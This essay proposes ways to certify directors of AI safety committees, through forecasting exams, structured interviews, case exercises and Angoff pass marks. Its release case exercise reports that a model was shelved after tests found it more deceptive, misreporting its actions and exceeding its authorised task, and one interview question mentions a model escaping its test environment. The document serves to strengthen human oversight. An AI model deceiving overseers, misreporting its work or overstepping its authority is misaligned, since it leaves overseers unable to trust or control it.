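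The same people were too optimistic about green technology, expecting direct air capture to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as it did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. A committee could have its members write down their estimates before anyone speaks, then take the median.

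Experts have continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

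Individual experts may still have forecast well. A median forecast should turn out too low half the time, and scoring an expert properly requires knowing how likely they thought a result of 33% was. A reader also commented that GPT-5.2 had solved five problems in a set of 15. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. But the panel was forecasting the recorded score, and its forecast was off by four years.

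### Capabilities and safety

Forecasts of AI capabilities matter to a safety committee because a director who expects slow progress may schedule stronger security for 2030 and need it in 2026. But accurate forecasts don't show whether someone can tell a good safeguard from a bad one. A person who assumes that AI will always improve faster than experts think would have done very well on the questions in the table, even if they knew nothing about evaluations, monitoring or theft.

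In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and how worried they were about the long-run risks. On this evidence, an appointing body can't use a good short-run record to decide whose opinion on catastrophe to believe.

The committee's questions are also usually conditional. It needs to know how likely a serious misuse is if it approves a release, and how likely if it insists on another month of tests. It will do only one of these, so one of the two forecasts can never be scored. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. People's skill at one kind of question may not carry over to the other either.

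Examiners can at least choose ordinary questions that are closer to a director's job. For example, they could ask, "Will outside testers publish a way past this model's refusals within 30 days of its release?" This question is about a safeguard, and its answer will be known within weeks.

### The number of questions

To compare two forecasters fairly, an assessor gives them the same questions and subtracts one person's Brier score from the other's on each. The number of questions needed to detect a true average difference *d* is

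*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / *d*)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the differences, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If σ is 0.25 and one forecaster is truly better by 0.05, then *n* = (2.8 × 0.25 / 0.05)² = 196 resolved questions.

An advantage of 0.05 is large. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that superforecasters once led the best AI system on ForecastBench, the Institute's test for AI forecasters, by only 0.017. With the same σ, detecting that gap would take about 1,700 questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If they came in groups of ten about the same event, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the required 196 questions would become about 550.

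Answering 196 questions at 15 minutes each would take a director 49 hours, more than twice as long as the NACD course, not counting time spent updating the forecasts. A director who answered four a month would finish in about four years. Chang's forecasters spent around four hours a week on their forecasts. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that time spent deliberating and frequent updating both predicted accuracy, so a busy director might score badly just for lack of time.

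A board choosing between two people can accept weaker evidence than a researcher can. Over 20 questions, a forecaster who is truly better by 0.05 has about a one in seven chance of showing a statistically significant lead, but will have the better score about four times in five. That is useful to a board with no other evidence, but it isn't enough for a certifying body to state publicly that one director forecasts better than another.

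*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* is a shorter test that takes an hour and combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. According to its developers' abstract, it explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. A review of the same name in Telling the Future, by a former Good Judgment Project forecaster, puts the figure at over 60%, and at about 40% for the reasoning tasks alone. The forecasting questions still take a month or more to resolve. The test is also better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones. A third of known superforecasters scored at or below the 75th percentile, so they would have failed an exam that passed only the top quarter.

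### Good scores without good judgment

Candidates who choose their own questions can pick easy ones. Forty questions such as "Will this company go bankrupt by Friday?", each answered with 1%, would produce a near-perfect score of 0.0001. Waiting also helps. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) shows that forecasting gets easier as the date of the outcome approaches. All candidates should therefore answer the same questions at the same time. Where that's impossible, the examiner can compare each answer with other people's answers to the same question, as Chang's team did.

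Copying the crowd is even easier. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given and none reliably did better, so a candidate who just copied the price would have beaten nearly all of them.

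Candidates can also submit an AI system's forecasts. On 5 September 2026, an AI won a season of the Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. People disagree about how much this proves. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters still beat the best bots on 99 questions from the first half of the year. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a superforecaster who works with an AI forecasting company likens the tournament wins to exhibition matches.

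An examiner doesn't need to settle that dispute, because an AI system only has to forecast better than a typical director to be useful for cheating. Requiring written reasons for forecasts made at home would catch very few cheats, since an AI system can write those too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Five minutes later, it gave a probability of 7% with four paragraphs of explanation.

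The exam should test candidates without an AI forecasting system, and also test whether they can find a mistake in one's work. Directors may have these systems at work. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a forecasting company already forecasts likely changes in regulation for a large American firm. But a director who can only pass on an AI's answer adds nothing to the committee, and on a safety committee the AI may come from the company whose models are under review.

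Directors also have inside information. A member of OpenAI's safety committee may know whether a model will come out in March, and could vote to delay it. An accurate forecast would then show access or influence rather than judgment. Publishing it could reveal the company's plans, and betting on it could break the company's rules or the law. Examiners should exclude questions about a candidate's own company, its partners and any competitor whose confidential information the candidate has seen.

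### A supervised test

These problems point to a half-day exam in a supervised room, without phones, market prices or AI systems. It would have three parts.

1. **Sixty seed questions (two hours).** Candidates give a range that they are 90% sure contains each answer. Topics vary, and include evaluation results, security incidents and delays to releases. Examiners write new questions for each sitting and also score the width of the ranges.
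2. **Thirty forecasts (90 minutes).** All candidates get the same short briefing on each question and can't change their answers afterwards. Every question resolves within three months. Examiners compare each candidate's score with the other candidates' scores on the same questions, leaving out any that raise a conflict.
3. **An AI system's forecast (30 minutes).** Examiners have planted one serious mistake in the reasoning, such as a poor choice of past cases. Candidates find it and say how they would change the probability.

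The first part would provide most of the evidence. A well-calibrated candidate's ranges should contain about 54 of the 60 answers. With a pass mark of 48 and independent questions, such a candidate would fail less than 1% of the time. A candidate whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time would almost never pass, but one whose ranges contain it 80% of the time would pass more than half the time. The exam would therefore fail most severely overconfident candidates but pass many whose overconfidence is ordinary.

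With only 30 questions, the second part can't rank candidates reliably. It could identify someone who is repeatedly certain and wrong, and it would give everyone some feedback three months later.

A pass would show that the candidate, working alone, could judge roughly how much they didn't know about fairly ordinary facts and events. The certificate should be worded to cover no more than that, because someone could pass without being able to read a safety case or refuse a chief executive. A bad fail may be more useful to the committee than a pass. If a member says they are 90% sure the monitoring works, the others should know before they vote that this member is right only about 60% of the time when they express that much confidence.

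## Testing judgment with interviews, cases and simulations

Interviews and exercises can test skills that a forecasting exam leaves out. Employers have long used them, and psychologists have studied for decades how well the scores predict job performance.

### What predicts performance at work

The table gives the correlation between each measure and job performance. The standard figures used to come from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) revised most of them downwards in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*.

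| Measure | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | One setting in ten should fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewers score the answers by fixed rules. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. In a work sample, the candidate does a piece of the job. An assessment centre is a series of exercises, such as role-plays, that trained assessors watch. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later raised the estimated correlation between assessment-centre scores and job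 performance to 0.33, because employers mostly use assessment centres for managers, whose performance ratings are less reliable than those of other employees.

A structured interview at the low end of its range, 0.18, is no better than an average unstructured one, so the design matters a great deal. The figure for experience shows that years in a job predict very little about how well someone does it, which is a reason to be wary of requirements based on years, such as the five that the CISSP and CISM both require.

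Researchers still dispute the corrections behind these figures. An employer usually has performance records only for the people it hired, and their test scores vary less than those of all applicants. This makes the correlation look weaker than it is, so researchers adjust it:

corrected correlation = *r* × *U* / √(1 + *r*² × (*U*² − 1))

Here *r* is the observed correlation and *U* is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of scores among the people studied. If a company hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, *U* is about 1.67, and the correction raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.46. If it hires on some other basis, Sackett and colleagues calculate that *U* will usually be below about 1.11, and the correction raises 0.30 to at most 0.33. About 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the company had usually chosen some other way, but earlier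 reviews applied the large correction to all the studies.

Critics reply that scores can vary less among existing employees too, and that making no correction also assumes something nobody has measured. Sackett's team responds in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they support correcting whenever a study contains the necessary information. By contrast, Schoen (2023) argues in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* that using any corrected figure to select people is dubious. A certifying body needn't wait for them to agree, because structured interviews rank well above unstructured ones in both the old and the new estimates.

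None of this research was about company directors. Most of it measures performance by supervisors' ratings, as *Interpreting validity evidence* (2023) notes, and a director has no supervisor. The chief executive could rate directors, but might give the lowest rating to the one who asked the best questions. Huffcutt and Murphy write in *Structured interviews* that some kinds of structured interview also seem to work less well for highly complex jobs. The figure of 0.42 is therefore a good reason to structure an interview, but it doesn't measure how well the interview will predict a director's performance.

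### A structured interview

*The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) lists 15 ways to add structure to an interview. The 104 interviews it reviewed used about six each. Every candidate got the same questions in 74% of them, 66% used rating scales that describe what each score means, and 45% had more than one interviewer. Only 4% stopped interviewers from discussing candidates between interviews, although doing so costs nothing. Nobody has worked out which combination of these methods is best, so a certifying body could reasonably use all the inexpensive ones.

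The questions should come from the eight competences a safety committee needs. Comparing a release plan with the company's framework and interpreting an evaluation are easier to test on paper, which leaves six. Assessors ask the questions in this order and allow ten minutes for each:

1. **Using the committee's powers.** Tell us about the most recent time you tried to stop or delay something that a chief executive or another senior person wanted.
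2. **Testing a safety argument.** Two safeguards each stop 95% of attacks. A manager says that together they stop 99.75%. What would you ask?
3. **Overseeing internal training and testing.** The company paused a training run after a model got out of its test environment. What would you need to see before agreeing to restart it?
4. **Judging the security of weights.** Managers want to send a copy of the model's weights to an outside evaluator. What would you ask before agreeing?
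5. **Assessing an incident report.** A report blames an engineer's mistake and recommends retraining the engineer. What else do you want to know?
6. **Choosing and challenging experts.** Your network security adviser assures you that the model isn't hiding any abilities. How much does that reassure you?

The first question asks for the most recent occasion because a candidate who can choose any occasion will choose their best. Huffcutt and Murphy say interviewers often word such questions so loosely that some candidates describe what they usually do and others describe their best performance. They also count five mental steps in answering a question about the past, from understanding the question to putting the story in order. Candidates could receive the questions 20 minutes beforehand, and assessors could ask everyone the same short follow-ups, such as "What did you know at the time?" and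 "What did you do next?"

A rating scale for the first question might read as follows, with 2 and 4 for answers that fall in between.

| Rating | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| 1 (weak) | The candidate talks about being willing to speak up in general, or describes raising a doubt and dropping it as soon as the senior person disagreed. |
| 3 (adequate) | The candidate names the decision, the evidence they had and what they said. They did something more after the first conversation, such as putting the objection in writing. |
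| 5 (strong) | The candidate also says what would have changed their mind, what the disagreement cost them and what they did once the decision was final. They name someone who was there. |

For example, a hospital director might say, "I asked the board to postpone a new records system because nobody had tried restoring the backups. The chief executive was furious, since the delay would have cost £2 million. I offered to withdraw my objection if a test restore worked. The board overruled me, so I had my vote recorded and got them to run the test in the first week." This answer earns a 5 if the candidate also names a colleague who can confirm it. The mark doesn't depend on whether the candidate won the vote or whether the backups were faulty.

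Two assessors rate each answer before they hear the next one, and don't discuss the answers until both have handed in their ratings. If their ratings differ by two points or more, a third assessor listens to a recording.

### A case about releasing a model

A case exercise requires a candidate to make a decision rather than talk about decisions, as they would in an interview. OpenAI supplied a good example in September 2026.

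On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model was due in October. *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* (NDTV Profit) reports that it was less likely than the previous version to give up on hard tasks, but sometimes tried to use external tools when doing so could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that it was more deceptive in tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The original press report didn't name them, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal).

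The exercise puts this decision to a safety committee, whatever part OpenAI's real committee played. The candidate receives about eight pages:

- **A memo asking the committee to approve the release.** The examiners invent this memo and tell candidates so. It says that the new model gives up less often and that the company's developer conference is tomorrow. It continues: "Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of tests, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many serious flags as Sol."
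- **Extracts from OpenAI's launch announcement and system card of 3 September**, which contain those figures.
- **A page from the safety staff** with the reported findings on GPT-6.1 Astra. It gives no numbers, because the press accounts don't.
- **A summary of the committee's powers**, taken from the California Attorney General's memorandum.

Every figure in the memo is real, but all of them describe the wrong model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are about GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, and the committee is deciding on GPT-6.1 Astra. A candidate can find the mistake by checking the model's name and the date in the extracts. It is an easy one to miss, since some of the press coverage also calls the newer model "Astra". (OpenAI itself didn't make this argument.)

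Candidates have an hour to read the papers and write a recommendation of up to 400 words. An evaluator sits in the room to answer factual questions. Each candidate then spends 15 minutes with an assessor who plays the chief executive from a script. The chief executive offers to monitor all of the model's tool use for the first month if the committee approves the release today.

| What the candidate does | Marks |
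|---|---|
| Finds that the reassuring figures describe GPT-6 Astra, and explains why they may not hold for GPT-6.1 | 4 |
| Asks which two evaluations got worse, by how much and over how many tests | 3 |
| Explains why a model that misreports its own actions is harder to supervise | 3 |
| Weighs what users would lose from a delay, without counting revenue or the conference | 2 |
| Recommends something the committee can require, with conditions that someone could check | 4 |
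| Says what evidence would reverse the recommendation | 2 |
| Judges the chief executive's offer by whether it deals with the problem | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** |

No marks depend on the verdict. Suppose one candidate writes, "Shelve it. Deceptive AI is too dangerous, and nothing would change my mind." OpenAI made the same decision, but this answer earns perhaps two marks out of 20. Another candidate spots the wrong model and recommends a trial with 50 companies. The trial would start only after staff had rerun the missing tests on GPT-6.1 with external tools switched off, and would end if the model misreported its work in more than 1% of sampled tasks. That answer already has ten marks, and the candidate can earn the rest through good questions and a sensible reply to the chief executive. An excellent answer might add that a model that keeps working at a task for longer could also be more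 likely to exceed its authority, so the improvement and the problem may have the same cause.

Marking candidates on their verdict would also reward them for having read the news. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In hindsight, OpenAI may seem to have lost little by the delay, but nobody knows what would have happened if GPT-6.1 had gone on sale.

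### Tabletop simulations

In a case exercise, each candidate works through one decision on paper. In a tabletop simulation, a group plays out a longer series of events, and each player's choices change the situation the others face.

Intelligence Rising is one such game about the future of AI. Teams play governments and AI companies, and in each round they choose what to research, how much effort to put into safety and whether to cooperate with rivals. Facilitators then work out the consequences. The organisers have written that races between teams tend to make the situation less stable, that players often reach international agreements but struggle to make them last, and that cybersecurity matters more than many players expect.

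The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a similar exercise. Its roles include political leaders, heads of AI companies and AI systems. The group used such games to help write the scenario, because players think of moves that a lone author would miss.

These are good reasons for a safety committee to play. A committee that rehearses a breach might discover that nobody knows who can order a training run to stop, or that the chair's phone number is out of date. But the organisers designed the games to explore possible futures, not to grade players, and there is no good evidence that an individual's score would measure their judgment. A cautious player may look wise if rivals agree to slow down but naive if they race ahead. Each person may also make only three or four decisions that matter in a four-hour game with eight players.

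To make scores comparable, an examiner can replace the other players with scripted actors, as in the meeting with the chief executive. But this makes the simulation much less useful, because the actors can't surprise the candidate with an idea the examiner hadn't thought of.

### How many cases an exam needs

Medical schools have tested students for decades with actors who play patients. They found that a student who does well with one patient may do badly with the next, because the student knows more about chest pain than headaches. Directors probably vary in the same way. A former drug company executive might quickly spot a weak trial design but have no idea what to ask about an employee who copied an AI model's weights.

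The Spearman-Brown formula shows how reliability grows as an exam adds similar cases:

reliability of *n* cases = *n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one case, assumed to be 0.2. This figure is plausible but made up, and a certifying body would have to replace it with its own.

| Cases | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.80 |

Examiners often want a reliability of at least 0.8 before they use a score to decide someone's career, and that takes 16 cases. If a perfectly reliable version of the exam would correlate 0.5 with performance, a single case would correlate only about 0.22, close to the figure for an unstructured interview. A 16-case exam would correlate about 0.45.

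Sixteen 75-minute cases would take 20 hours. Shorter cases use the time better. If 15-minute cases had a reliability of only 0.15, the exam would need 23 of them, but they would take less than six hours in total. A short case might consist of one slide, one page of test results and the question "What would you ask before voting?"

Adding cases improves reliability much more than adding assessors. Suppose 20% of the variation in marks comes from candidates' general ability, 60% from how well the case suits them and 20% from the assessor. With two assessors marking the same case, reliability rises from 0.20 to about 0.22. If each assessor marks a different case instead, it rises to 0.33 for the same assessor time. The meeting and the written recommendation both belong to the Astra case, so they count as one case, however many people mark them.

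### Cheaper tests

A certifying body that can't afford 16 cases could use situational judgment tests, which describe a situation and ask candidates to judge possible responses. Sackett and colleagues put their correlation with job performance at 0.26. An even cheaper version gives only one response for each situation, and candidates rate how effective it is. For example:

> A manager reports that a model passed every safety test. A director asks who chose the tests, learns that the training team did, and votes for release. How effective was the director, from 1 to 5?

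Candidates can answer about 40 single-response items in an hour, so the result depends much less on whether one situation happened to suit them. *The validity of single-response situational judgment tests* (2025) found a correlation of 0.18 between scores and performance, or 0.20 after correction. Most of the studies took place in laboratories where little depended on the result, so candidates trying to win a board seat might answer differently. The test shows whether a candidate recognises a poor question, but not whether they would think of a better one.

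Video interviews save travel but seem to be less structured. Among the interviews that Levashina and colleagues reviewed, those held in person used an average of 6.5 kinds of structure, compared with 4.3 for those held by video. The researchers expect structure to help phone and video interviews more than in-person ones, so a certifying body that moves its interviews online should keep the fixed questions and rating scales.

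### Coaching, bias and fluent speakers

Only a few dozen people sit on these safety committees, and many of them know each other, so a planted flaw could become common knowledge within a month. The Astra case is public, so it can only serve as a practice paper. Cases used in the actual assessment would need invented companies and figures.

Sackett and colleagues note that people can improve at work samples and knowledge tests through study more readily than they can change their personality. Some coaching is harmless because it teaches part of the job, such as checking which model a test result describes. Other coaching only teaches candidates to repeat phrases from the marking guide, such as "What would change my mind is...". Including some cases with no planted flaw would help assessors distinguish candidates who have learned the skill from those who have learned to expect a flaw, because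 the latter will invent one. Assessors should deduct marks for invented flaws, since a director who raises false alarms at every meeting soon loses the board's attention.

People form impressions within minutes, so Levashina and colleagues suggest limiting small talk before an interview. This feels unfriendly, but it gives every candidate the same start. Assessors also shouldn't see the candidate's CV, because a famous employer can make a vague answer seem insightful.

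An assessor who would have shelved GPT-6.1 may mark down a well-argued case for releasing it. The certifying body can check for this bias by writing two versions of an answer that differ only in the verdict and giving each to half of the assessors. If the average marks differ by more than chance would explain, the assessors need retraining or the marking guide needs tightening.

In Sackett's figures, White candidates scored higher than Black candidates by 0.23 standard deviations in structured interviews, 0.32 in unstructured ones and 0.67 on work samples. These averages don't show whether prejudice, unequal access to training or something in the tests caused the gaps. A case exercise is a kind of work sample, so assessors should at least mark the written part without knowing who wrote it.

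The tendency to overrate fluent speakers may be the hardest problem to solve. Huffcutt and Murphy warn that some candidates can make ordinary experiences sound spectacular, and that carefully written rating scales don't fully protect interviewers from this. Their example is an excellent tax accountant who seems distant in an interview and loses the job to a livelier but less capable rival. A safety committee might similarly overlook an evaluator who speaks English as a third language and has found more flaws than anyone else in the room.

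To limit the effect of charm on scores, one of the two interview assessors could work only from a transcript. If the assessor in the room gives a candidate 5 and the one reading the transcript gives 3, the extra points may have come from charm. Some of that charm is useful, because a director who finds a serious flaw has to persuade others to act on it. Assessors should test persuasion in the meeting with the chief executive and mark it separately, so that it can't raise a candidate's score for understanding an evaluation.

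## Combining the evidence, setting the pass mark and renewing the certificate

A candidate may do well in the exam and badly in the case exercises, but have an impressive career. The certifying body needs a rule for combining this evidence into one decision, and it should publish the rule before anyone applies.

### Evidence for each competence

| Competence | Main evidence | Can other strengths make up for a weakness? |
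|---|---|---|
| Using the committee's powers | Exam for the rules; a confirmed occasion of opposing a senior colleague | For the rules, yes; for the occasion, no |
| Interpreting an evaluation | Case exercises | No |
| Testing a safety argument | Case exercises | No |
| Overseeing internal training and testing | Case exercises and interview | Yes |
| Judging the security of weights | Exam and career record | Yes |
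| Holding the company to its framework | Exam, with the documents supplied | Yes |
| Assessing an incident report | Case exercises | Yes |
| Choosing and challenging experts | Interview | Yes |

A simple average across the eight competences would pass people with serious gaps. A company lawyer who scored 95% on six competences and 30% on the other two, evaluations and safety arguments, would average 79% but might still accept a figure like "11.3 hours" without questioning it.

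Setting a minimum for all eight causes the opposite problem. If a competent candidate has a 90% chance of clearing each minimum, and the chances are independent, only 43% of competent candidates would clear all eight. With three minimums, 73% would. The scheme therefore has three: a total score on the exam, a total score on the cases about evaluations and safety arguments, and the confirmed occasion. (A minimum on the cases is only fair if there are enough of them, perhaps 23 short ones.)

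In the exam, strong marks on the committee's powers can offset weak marks on security, because the committee can get security advice from a colleague or an outside firm. The certificate should still show the holder's result in each area, in broad bands, to help avoid appointing a committee whose members all have the same gap.

### What ISO/IEC 17024 requires

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), replaced the 2012 version in March 2026 and added requirements for certifiers that use AI.

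The standard allows an organisation to both train people and certify them. The final draft of the new edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), treats the combination as a threat to impartiality that the organisation has to control. For example, a business school that sells a course for directors and also awards the certificate must not suggest that its own students will find certification easier or cheaper, or insist on its own course if an equivalent one exists elsewhere. Its lecturers can examine people they taught only if the school can show how it handles the conflict of interest. A draft from February of that year (ISO/IEC, 2025) also excluded anyone who had trained or examined a candidate from the final decision.

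A certifier of safety directors should go further and sell no training. It will be tempted to sell some because it will have few candidates. If fifty candidates a year each paid £1,140, the fee a British actuary pays for a practising certificate, the certifier would receive £57,000, which wouldn't cover staff and a steady supply of new cases. A levy on the developers is a better source of money, though the certifier would have to manage the financial pressure that this creates too.

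The two drafts contain other rules that a new scheme could easily neglect. The certifier must base the scheme on a job analysis, involve the groups it affects without letting any one of them dominate, and check that its examiners mark consistently. It must make every certification decision itself and can't restrict certification to members of an association. Anyone who asks must be able to find out whether a person's certificate is still valid and what it covers.

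Meeting all these requirements wouldn't show that certified directors do better work. ISO/IEC define validity as evidence that an assessment measures what the scheme intends it to measure. A good vocabulary test could satisfy that definition if the scheme was designed to test whether directors know the vocabulary of AI.

### Setting a pass mark with five judges

The exam has 60 questions, and somebody has to decide how many right answers are enough. A common way is the Angoff method, which *Insights into the Angoff method* describes. Each judge goes through the questions and estimates what share of barely competent candidates would get each one right. Adding up a judge's estimates gives the score that this judge expects from a barely competent candidate. The pass mark is the average of the judges' totals:

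pass mark = Σ (all judges' estimates for all questions) / number of judges

If a judge thinks 80 out of 100 barely competent directors would know who can halt a release at OpenAI, the judge writes down 0.8 for that question. Here are the totals of five invented judges.

| Judge | Powers and frameworks (20 questions) | Evaluations (20) | Security and incidents (10) | Arguments about severe risks (10) | Total |
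|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company lawyer | 16 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 41 |
| Security manager | 15 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Evaluator | 14 | 14 | 7 | 6 | 41 |
| Researcher worried about AI risk | 16 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 48 |
| Researcher sceptical of AI risk | 15 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 35 |
| **Average** | **15.2** | **12.8** | **7.4** | **5.6** | **41** |

The pass mark is 41, and three of the judges' estimates are within a point of it. But the two researchers' estimates are 13 points apart, and more than half of that gap comes from the ten questions on severe risks. The worried researcher thinks any competent director knows the case for loss of control, while the sceptic thinks many competent directors have never needed to read it. They agree fairly well on how hard the questions are but disagree about what a competent director is. *Angoff anchor statements* makes the general point that judges will give different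 estimates if they picture different candidates.

The disagreement matters because it makes the pass mark depend on who is on the panel. The mark would rise to 43.6 if a second worried researcher, giving the same estimates as the first, replaced the sceptic, and fall to 38.4 if a second sceptic replaced the worried researcher. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 41 and a standard deviation of 6, about a third would pass with the higher mark and two-thirds with the lower one.

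The judges should therefore agree on a written profile of the barely competent director before they look at any questions. *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* (Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues, 2018) calls this step highly critical. For the disputed questions, the profile might read: "Can state the main arguments for and against loss of control, and need not think it likely." Both researchers could estimate how such a director would do on those questions.

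They can then see each other's estimates and revise their own. Suppose the worried researcher comes down to 45 and the sceptic goes up to 39. The pass mark hardly changes, at 41.2, but replacing either researcher with someone who gives the same estimate as the other would now move it by 1.2 points instead of 2.6.

*Insights into the Angoff method* reports that a second round of estimates makes judges agree more, but it also describes a study in which group discussion narrowed the spread of estimates without bringing them closer to how candidates actually performed. The certifying body should therefore try the questions out on real people and show the judges the results.

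Five judges is also a small panel. *Standard setting*, a comparison of two methods, lists recommended panel sizes including 5 to 10, 10 to 15 and 5 to 30. In the first round above, the judges' totals have a standard deviation of 4.6, which Ricker takes as the standard error of the pass mark. The usual formula for the standard error of an average divides the standard deviation by √5, which gives 2.1 and a 95% confidence interval of about 35 to 47. Fifteen judges with the same spread would narrow the interval to about 38 to 44. *Angoff anchor statements* cites simulations in which panels of 15 that mixed experts and non-experts gave the most precise pass marks, so experienced directors who know little about AI could fill some of the places.

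Fabrey and colleagues would keep people who sell exam preparation off the panel. They also stress that choosing the pass mark is a policy decision that no calculation can settle. The certifying body starts from the judges' average, then has to decide whether it would rather risk passing directors who aren't competent or failing directors who are.

### How many of the passes are mistakes

Suppose 200 people apply, of whom 40 are competent, and the exam classifies 80% of each group correctly. It passes 32 of the 40 competent applicants and 20% of the other 160, which is also 32. So 64 people pass, and half of them are not competent.

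The exam is right 80% of the time, but applicants who aren't competent outnumber the competent four to one, so even the small share of them who pass make up half of all those who pass. If half of the applicants were competent, 80% of those who passed the same exam would be too.

Suppose the 64 people who passed the exam must also pass case exercises that are equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the exam's. About 26 competent people and 6 others would pass both. About 80% of those 32 people would be competent, but the scheme would have turned away about 14 of the 40 competent people.

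| Rule | Competent people who pass | Others who pass | Share of passes who are competent | Competent people turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam alone | 32 | 32 | 50% | 8 |
| Exam alone, with a higher pass mark | 24 | 12 | 66% | 16 |
| Exam and cases, independent | 26 | 6 | 80% | 14 |
| Exam and cases, with shared mistakes | 28 | 16 | 64% | 12 |
| Either the exam or the cases | 38 | 58 | 40% | 2 |

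The higher pass mark is based on the assumption that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. It fails 20 more unqualified people than the ordinary exam, but also 8 more competent ones. It is the better choice if certifying an unqualified director does more than 0.4 times as much harm as rejecting a competent one, which is surely true on a safety committee. Adding independent cases is better still, because more competent people pass and fewer unqualified ones do.

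In practice, the exam and the cases will produce some of the same errors. A former consultant who has learned to sound precise may impress the markers on both. Another candidate may score too highly on both because a coaching course covered them, or because the candidate knows a great deal about the one company whose incidents supplied most of the material. A competent candidate who reads English slowly may run out of time on both.

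The row for shared mistakes assumes that someone who wrongly passed the exam has a 50% chance of wrongly passing the cases too, instead of 20%, and that a competent person who passed the exam has an 87.5% chance of passing the cases. Under these assumptions, sixteen unqualified people pass both, rather than six. A certifying body that simply multiplied the two error rates would therefore badly underestimate how many unqualified people it certifies.

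The certifying body can vary the tests so that they are less likely to misjudge the same candidates. The people who write and mark the exam should be different from those who write and mark the cases, and the cases should come from different companies. Phoning a witness about a candidate's past disagreement with a chief executive tests something the candidate can't fake by writing well, as long as the certifying body chooses some of the people it calls.

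The White House Accord's signatories may need about 30 directors between them. Independent tests would supply 32, so few of them could decline without leaving seats empty. A company that can't fill its seats will press the certifying body to lower the pass mark, but recruiting stronger applicants would serve the company better.

### When candidates use AI

Candidates who get answers from an AI system make these figures worse. If 16 of the 160 unqualified people cheat undetected and all 16 pass, 77 people pass in total and only 42% of those 77 are competent.

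ISO/IEC already expected certifiers to confirm each candidate's identity, supervise the exam, keep out unauthorised aids and check the results for signs of cheating. Directors should therefore sit the whole exam in a supervised room, as with the forecasting test. Travel costs are a poor reason to let them sit it at home, because there are relatively few of them.

Before each sitting, the examiners should give the exam to a leading AI system. If the system passes, the exam is worthless without supervision, because candidates could use AI to answer it. The examiners should use a system that sends no data to a developer whose directors are about to sit the exam, since the developer could otherwise see the questions.

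One of the case exercises should let candidates use AI. As in the forecasting test, the examiners plant a serious mistake, but here they put it in an AI system's summary of an evaluation. A candidate who checks the original report, or asks the system where a number came from, is doing what a committee needs its members to do.

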